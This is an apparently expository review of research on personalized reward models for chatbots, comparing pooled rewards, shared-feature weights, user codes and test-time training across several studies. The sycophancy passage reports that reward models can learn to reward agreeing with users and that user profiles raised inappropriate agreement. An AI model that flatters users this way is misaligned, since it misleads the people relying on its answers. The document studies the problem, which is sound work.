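The last row matters most for telling mistakes from differences in taste. In PRISM, people mostly judged answers to their own prompts, so differences between people are hard to separate from differences between questions. Community Alignment shows how people disagree about the same answers. Asking the same people some of those questions again would show how much of their disagreement lasts.

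### One reward or many?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should give up the single pooled reward because it serves an average user who may not exist. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't formally apply to RLHF. The remaining claim is that every way of combining preferences favors some people over others. The Pell Grant example supports this claim, since either A or B can win depending on the rule.

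Gârbacea's more practical argument is that small mismatches add up. If 60 percent of users want direct answers, the other 40 percent do not get what they want. If users also split 60–40 over formality and length, and the three preferences are independent, only 22 percent are in the majority on all three. A personal reward could help the other 78 percent without making the answers worse for anyone else.

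One reply is that individual users supply too little data. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a reward fitted to one user's few comparisons is noisy, while a pooled reward is precise but wrong for anyone who differs from the pool. Suppose each comparison tests only one preference, such as how much a user likes longer responses, and the user is about equally likely to choose either response. After n comparisons, the typical error of a personal estimate is about 2 divided by the square root of n. If the user's true weight on length differs from the pooled one by 0.5, the personal estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one after about 16 comparisons. If the difference is only 0.2, that takes about 100. PRISM's median participant gave 19 comparisons, covering many preferences at once.

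Scarce data is a good reason to pool preferences on which people differ little, but a weaker reason to pool those on which they differ a lot. Gârbacea argues that methods that learn from a few examples make exhaustive labeling unnecessary. Park and colleagues propose learning shared features from everyone, or grouping similar users, so that each person needs to provide less data.

Another worry is that a model fitted to each user will flatter them, but pooling doesn't necessarily prevent this. Labelers with opposite opinions may all like to hear that they are right, and a reward model trained on their combined choices could learn to favor agreeing with whoever is asking. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this pattern in three datasets, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In Anthropic's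 data, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because the user was right. Mistaken claims about moral or personal matters are a better test. On those, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Pooled data can therefore reward or discourage flattery, depending on who answers and what the researchers ask them to judge. Personalization may still make the problem worse. In the same paper, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by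 about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

The reply that some standards should be the same for everyone is the hardest to dismiss, and Gârbacea largely accepts it. The paper proposes "bounded personalization," in which tone, length and technical level vary freely, while factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for all users. On value-laden topics, a system may adapt to the user only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

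This fits the PRISM survey, in which people agreed far more about accuracy than about values. But someone has to draw the boundaries, and they apply even to people who would have drawn them elsewhere. Gârbacea suggests setting the boundaries through open deliberation that people can contest, which is another way of combining conflicting preferences. Questions about abortion or religion would probably fall in the middle category, where a developer still has to decide how much an answer should depend on who is asking.

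## 2024 to 2026: Personal reward models for language models

Engineers wrote most of the features in the driving studies by hand, but Katz and colleagues suggested in 2021 learning one from many drivers' answers together. Several personal reward models for chatbots now work this way. A neural network f reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a short list of numbers, the *shared reward features*. User u has an equally short list of weights, w_u, and the reward is

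r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y)

This is the weighted sum from the driving studies, with learned features in place of average speed and distance to other cars. The network, which can have billions of parameters, is trained on many people's comparisons. A new user only has to give enough answers to fit the weights in the sum.

Three groups proposed this construction at about the same time. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, focus on how to fit the features and which questions to ask a new user. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, ask how many people the training data should include. The third version is *LoRe*, by Bose and colleagues. PREC, the method for assistive robots, also shares features between users but gives each group of users its own small network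 instead of weights.

### Fitting features and weights together

Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Each cell records which answer that person preferred. With 1,000 people and 5,000 pairs, the table has five million cells. If six features are enough, 36,000 numbers describe all the underlying preferences, with six weights for each person and six feature differences for each pair. The network computes the feature differences from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

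The software has to find the weights and the features at the same time, again by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. This is harder than finding either alone because the reward depends on their product, so many combinations fit equally well. For example, the predictions stay the same if every feature is doubled and every weight halved, or if two features are replaced with their sum and difference and the weights are changed to match.

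Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot from run to run when training started from random values. They made training more stable by starting from a *singular value decomposition*, a standard way of approximating a large table with a few patterns. They also penalized large user weights.

The training data must show which answers came from the same person, although an anonymous ID number is enough. Barreto and colleagues tested whether this matters by taking an ordinary pooled reward model, keeping its learned features, and refitting only the last layer to each new user. The refitted model predicted users' choices no better than the pooled model did.

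For example, if half the labelers like long answers and half like short ones, their preferences cancel in the pooled fit, and training does little to make the network represent length. If the earlier layers drop that feature, refitting the last layer cannot recover it.

The people in the training data must also differ in enough ways. If everyone who likes detail likes formality to the same degree, their choices depend only on the sum of a response's detail and formality, so the system cannot learn the two preferences separately from their comparisons. It may then be unable to learn that a new user wants detailed but casual responses, however many questions she answers.

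It also helps if several people judge the same pair of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues say most available datasets lack this overlap, which leaves the fitting problem without a unique solution. They therefore relied heavily on language models to simulate users.

### More people or more answers from each

A developer with money for 10,000 comparisons could buy 100 from each of 100 people or one from each of 10,000. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with this choice. It limits how far a model's average error on the collected answers can be from its average error over the whole population of users. For m people who give n answers each, the main term is

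√( 2 ln(2/δ) × (V_within / n + V_between) / m )

V_within measures how much the error varies between answers by the same person, and V_between how much the average error varies from person to person. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. (The full formula has a smaller term that shrinks faster as m grows.)

Adding people reduces both variances, but collecting more answers from each person reduces only the first. With a fixed group of people, some error therefore remains no matter how many questions each person answers.

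Suppose V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01. With 100 people giving 100 answers each, the sum in the brackets is 0.0104. Unlimited answers from the same people would lower it only to 0.01, which would improve the main term by about 2 percent. About 480 people giving one answer each would yield the same main term as the 100 people giving 10,000 answers in total.

For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a new person. But this is a poor way to collect data for learning shared features. If each labeler has a separate set of weights, suitable weights can explain any single answer, so the network learns almost nothing about the features from one answer per labeler. The bound covers the error in estimating how good a model is, but a developer also needs enough answers per person to fit the weights. Barreto and colleagues treat the bound as a guide to the trade-off,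 since recruiting so many people may not be feasible.

The same analysis gives a reason to keep the pooled reward where people agree. A model that can treat users differently has more ways to fit noise in the data. If all users want the same thing, this flexibility has no benefit, and the model will generally need more comparisons than a pooled one to reach the same accuracy.

### Fifteen questions for a new user

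When a new user arrives, the software freezes the network and fits only her weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which avoids the difficulties of learning features and weights together. With six weights, the problem is about the same size as learning a passenger's preferences about driving.

Shenfeld and colleagues also choose the questions. Let ψ be the difference between the features of two answers. The software keeps a matrix H that records how much the user's earlier answers have revealed in each direction:

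H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, the sum runs over the questions already asked, and p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer. The software then looks for the ψ with the largest value of

√( ψᵀ H⁻¹ ψ )

which is high when the reward difference between two answers is still uncertain.

For example, suppose the two features are length and formality, and β is 1. The user has answered eight questions, each comparing two answers that differed by 1 in length and not at all in formality, and the software gave her choices close to even odds. Each question adds 0.25 to H for length, so H is now 3 for length and still 1 for formality. Another such question about length scores 0.58, while one about formality scores 1, so the software asks about formality. If it had predicted her earlier choices with 95 percent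 confidence, each question would have added only about a fifth as much.

The software finds the direction in which its estimate of the user's reward is least certain, then steers a language model to write one answer toward each end of it. This creates a new pair rather than selecting one from a list, much as Sadigh and colleagues' method constructed new trajectories. Two identical answers score zero, so the method avoids the main flaw of volume removal. Unlike information gain, the score does not subtract the user's own uncertainty about her choice.

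In a test on simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. That cuts the number of questions by a little under two-thirds, close to the most that choosing questions could cut in the driving example once the passenger made mistakes. The two cases have different numbers of features, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that choosing questions can help a chatbot about as much as a car once a network has supplied the features.

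Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different users. The network did not see this list and had to learn its own features from the users' comparisons. The questions were not chosen to suit each user. After 10 answers from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70 percent of that user's other choices. Ten answers carry at most 10 bits, and identifying one user among 8,192 takes 13, so even perfectly chosen questions would not have been enough. After about 30 answers, more data brought only small improvements.

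The simplest way to use a person's weights in a chatbot is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes several answers and the user sees the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 answers per prompt from two other language models. On the simulated users' own scores, answers chosen by personal reward scored higher than those chosen by pooled reward, and the gap grew with the number of answers.

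### Other ways to represent a user

A developer can also give the reward model an extra input, a code that represents the user. In *variational preference learning*, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, one network converts a user's earlier comparisons into a probability distribution over possible codes. The model doesn't have to be fitted to each new user, because this network produces the code directly, but the network has to infer codes well from comparisons.

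*PAL*, also from 2024, places users and answers in the same space and gives an answer a higher reward the closer it is to the user's ideal point. It models each user's preferences as a mixture of a few prototypes learned from all users. This form can easily represent a preference for medium-length answers, as the Gaussian processes did for exoskeleton step lengths. A weighted sum of features can do so only if the network has learned a suitable feature.

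Shenfeld and colleagues compared these two methods with their own on simulated users with two preferences each. A language model acting as the user judged whether a personalized response beat an ordinary one. After five answers from a new user, their method won 77 percent of the time, and Poddar and colleagues' method won 78 percent. After 20 answers, the figures were 85 and 80 percent. *PAL* reached only 61 percent. The code-based method did not improve between 10 and 20 answers, which suggests it had trouble using a longer history.

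*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but changes how training prepares for new users. It uses *meta-learning*, training a model so that it adapts well from little data. For each training user, the software starts from a common set of weights and adjusts them using a tenth of that user's comparisons. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other nine-tenths and uses the results to improve both the common starting weights and the shared features. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in training.

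A new user's weights therefore start from a useful guess instead of zero or random values. This should matter most when she has given only a few answers.

### Simulated users and real people

A personal reward model can improve on a pooled one only to the extent that users disagree. If 95 percent of users prefer the same answer, a pooled model can already satisfy all but 5 percent of them. Researchers who simulate users choose how much those users disagree, so large gains in simulation show that a method works when tastes differ, but not how much real users' tastes differ.

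Shenfeld and colleagues built 84 simulated users by giving each two preferences from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as wordy or concise. They also used PRISM, the dataset of real people's ratings, but had language models add many more judgments to create the overlap it lacks. In both tests, five answers from a new user were enough to beat a pooled reward. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to do as well.

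They then tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose the better of two answers to each of 30 prompts. The software learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. For the last 15, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary answer and the other was a version adjusted to those weights. The volunteers did not know that the study had two parts. They preferred the adjusted version 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 77 percent.

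This is a good result for 15 questions, especially because the features came from simulated users. However, the volunteers did not compare their own version with one adjusted to a pooled reward or to another volunteer's weights, and the driving studies lacked this comparison too. If most volunteers liked more detail, for example, a version with more detail for everyone might have won as often.

Barreto and colleagues came closer to real preferences by using existing reward models, which had been trained on people's comparisons, as users. They held out one reward model at a time and learned its weights from 50 answers. In most cases, the method did as well as the pooled reward or significantly better. But the test covered only the more divisive examples, on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority.

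Cai and colleagues tested several methods on people's recorded choices. They used data from 1,287 PRISM participants, who averaged about six conversations each, and 40 labelers from OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries. They trained on half of the people and treated the other half as new users. Each Reddit labeler in the training half supplied 100 comparisons. For adaptation, each new user supplied about three conversations in the PRISM test or 50 comparisons in the Reddit test. The table shows how many of the new users' remaining choices each method predicted.

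| Method | What represents the user | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Nothing | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| *LoRe* | Weights on shared features | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Poddar and colleagues | A code computed from earlier comparisons | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| *PAL* | A mixture of prototypes | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| *SynthesizeMe* | A written description | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | Weights with a learned starting point | 64.9% | 69.0% |

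The weighted sum with shared features did worse than the pooled reward on PRISM, and none of the older methods clearly beat it there. Cai and colleagues' own method gained less than a point on PRISM and just over a point on the summaries. (A version built on a newer pretrained reward model did better, at 65.2 and 69.6 percent, but most of the other methods used the older one, so that comparison is less even.)

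Even these small gains may have little to do with differences between people. With only one shared feature, a positive weight scales a user's reward but can't change which answer scores higher. Adding a second feature helped only slightly, and more than two made no noticeable difference, so much of what the method learned was probably common to most users.

Three conversations may be too little to learn from, especially since people are inconsistent. If PRISM's participants repeated their choices only 68 percent of the time, like the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even a perfect personal reward could predict no more than about 80 percent of their choices. That is still well above 64 percent, but part of the gap would come from general qualities that the pooled reward had failed to capture.

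The Reddit labelers gave many more answers, but OpenAI had trained them to apply one standard. Neither dataset is therefore a very good test of personal rewards. Community Alignment would be a better test because it has many shared prompts.

### A separate model for each person

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. Two had simulated users, and the third had the five labelers who contributed most to OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Training a separate reward model for each person was one of the best methods. Only the method that Li, Lipton and Leqi proposed in 2024 did better overall. It trains one reward model with a learned code for each user, and also trains that model to predict choices without the code. Sharing data in this way improved accuracy by up to 6 percent.

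This seems to contradict the poor results of Shenfeld and colleagues' separate models, but the two studies used very different amounts of data. Dong and colleagues' datasets have between 53,000 and 333,000 comparisons from only five to eight users, and other people's comparisons are less useful when each user has supplied thousands.

The gains also depended on how much the users disagreed. In one simulated dataset, users had opposite preferences by design, so at least one disagreed with the others on every comparison. When users disagreed this strongly, the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36 percent. For the five Reddit labelers, who each agreed with the majority 81 to 87 percent of the time, nearly all the methods did about equally well, including the pooled reward.

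Averages can hide what happens to unusual users. One of the eight simulated users in the other dataset agreed with the majority on only 33 percent of comparisons. A separate model captured this user's preferences, but the pooled reward did not. Li and colleagues' method fell in between, because learning from other people helps less when those people want the opposite. PREC's small groups had the same difficulty.

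For new users, Dong and colleagues tried copying the reward model of the most similar existing user, which did only slightly better than the pooled reward. *Group preference optimization*, which uses meta-learning to predict a user's choices from earlier ones, did much better. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a simulated new user, it came close to a separate model trained on that user's full data. But when Cai and colleagues tested the same method on PRISM, it only matched the pooled reward, at 64.2 percent for new users. The difference again suggests that simulated users make personalization look easier than it is.

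Dong and colleagues also measured how much personalization weakens a reward model's performance on safety and reasoning. They took a model already trained for both and fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's preferences. They tested the copies on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with agreed correct answers. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20 percent on the two simulated datasets, but stayed about the same on the Reddit data, where personalization changed little.

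Some of this loss may come from the training method. Fine-tuning a whole network on a narrow set of comparisons can damage abilities those comparisons don't exercise. Freezing the shared features and fitting only a user's weights would leave the network intact, although those weights could still favor unsafe answers. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer can add agreed measures such as safety and factuality as extra features. Giving those features the same weight for every user would be one way to put Gârbacea's "bounded personalization" into practice.

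### Scoring answers without knowing the user

*Personalized RewardBench* tests how well reward models recognize an individual's preferences. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. A reward model gets a question right if it rates the first answer higher.

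The highest score was 75.94 percent, by Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that current reward models struggle with personalization, but by default they did not show the models any information about the user. If the two answers differed only in a personal preference that varied freely from user to user, such a model would be right about half the time. The 76 percent score therefore reflects the design of the test as much as the ability of the models.

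Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to an overlap between what one person wants and what people want in general. Their human ratings support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the matching answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the personal criteria, and the others about 1.5. The matching answers also scored higher for helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.6, so a reward model could pick many of them because they were more helpful.

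In a separate test, the researchers added the user's earlier questions to the reward model's input, which made the scores worse. Ordinary reward models have learned from prompts and answers, and a set of old questions resembles neither. Scores recovered, and often exceeded the original ones, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. The history contained useful information that the reward models couldn't extract themselves.

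The paper also tests whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark lead to better personalized answers when developers use them to choose a chatbot's answers or train the chatbot. Benchmark scores predicted answer quality better than scores on two earlier benchmarks did, but still weakly. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.26 for choosing the best of 16 answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

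### Telling the model about the user

A developer can put a user's earlier comparisons into the prompt and let a language model infer what she likes, which requires no separate weights or codes. In Barreto and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received ten comparisons from a simulated user and predicted her other choices no better than chance. Both models are now old, and a preference for adverbs may be harder to infer than one for short answers, but the result fits later evidence.

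Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested existing reward models that had been trained to read such comparisons. They reversed the labels, so that every answer the user had chosen appeared as rejected and the labels described a person with the opposite tastes. Some predictions should stay the same after this reversal, because nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. But on average, 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct before stayed the same.

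On one dataset, adding the comparisons to the prompt raised accuracy on the training data from 48 to 97 percent, so the models did use them in some way. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models identified users from clues such as the topics of their questions, without learning which answers those users liked. This would not help much with a new user.

Their solution is *test-time training*, which means adjusting some of the model's own parameters while it is in use. Let k be the list of internal activations that the network computes for an answer. Each earlier comparison changes a weight matrix W by

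η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

where η sets the size of the change and v is a direction associated with higher rewards. When the network later reads a new answer with activations k, the change in the output of that layer is v multiplied by

η Σ (k_chosen − k_rejected) · k

The sum over the user's comparisons plays the role of w_u, and k plays the role of the shared features. The personal part starts as a weighted sum, but later layers process it, so the final reward is not exactly a weighted sum. The update needs only a single pass through the network. Wang and colleagues report accuracy up to 5.85 percentage points higher than the best competing methods.

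Another option is to describe the user in words. *SynthesizeMe*, by Ryan and colleagues (2025), has a language model reason about a person's earlier choices and write a short description of her, which guides the scoring of new answers. The user can read and correct this description, which she can't do with 32 unnamed weights. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, *SynthesizeMe* did about as well as the pooled reward.

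Users can also write the description themselves. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for how they wanted a model to behave, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested these against their own method. Answers generated with a participant's instructions beat ordinary answers 62 percent of the time, while answers fitted to a learned reward beat them 77 percent of the time after five comparisons and 80 percent after ten. The test probably favored the learned reward, because the language models that judged the answers in place of the participants had also supplied most of the comparisons.

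ChatGPT's custom instructions work on the same principle as those PRISM instructions, and its memory and style settings can also work by adding text to the prompt. So these features don't show that a developer has fitted a reward model to each user. Adding text also takes less computation than choosing the best of 40 answers, because the chatbot writes only one answer instead of 40. In their PRISM experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues avoided some of that extra computation by steering the language model toward a high personal reward as it wrote.
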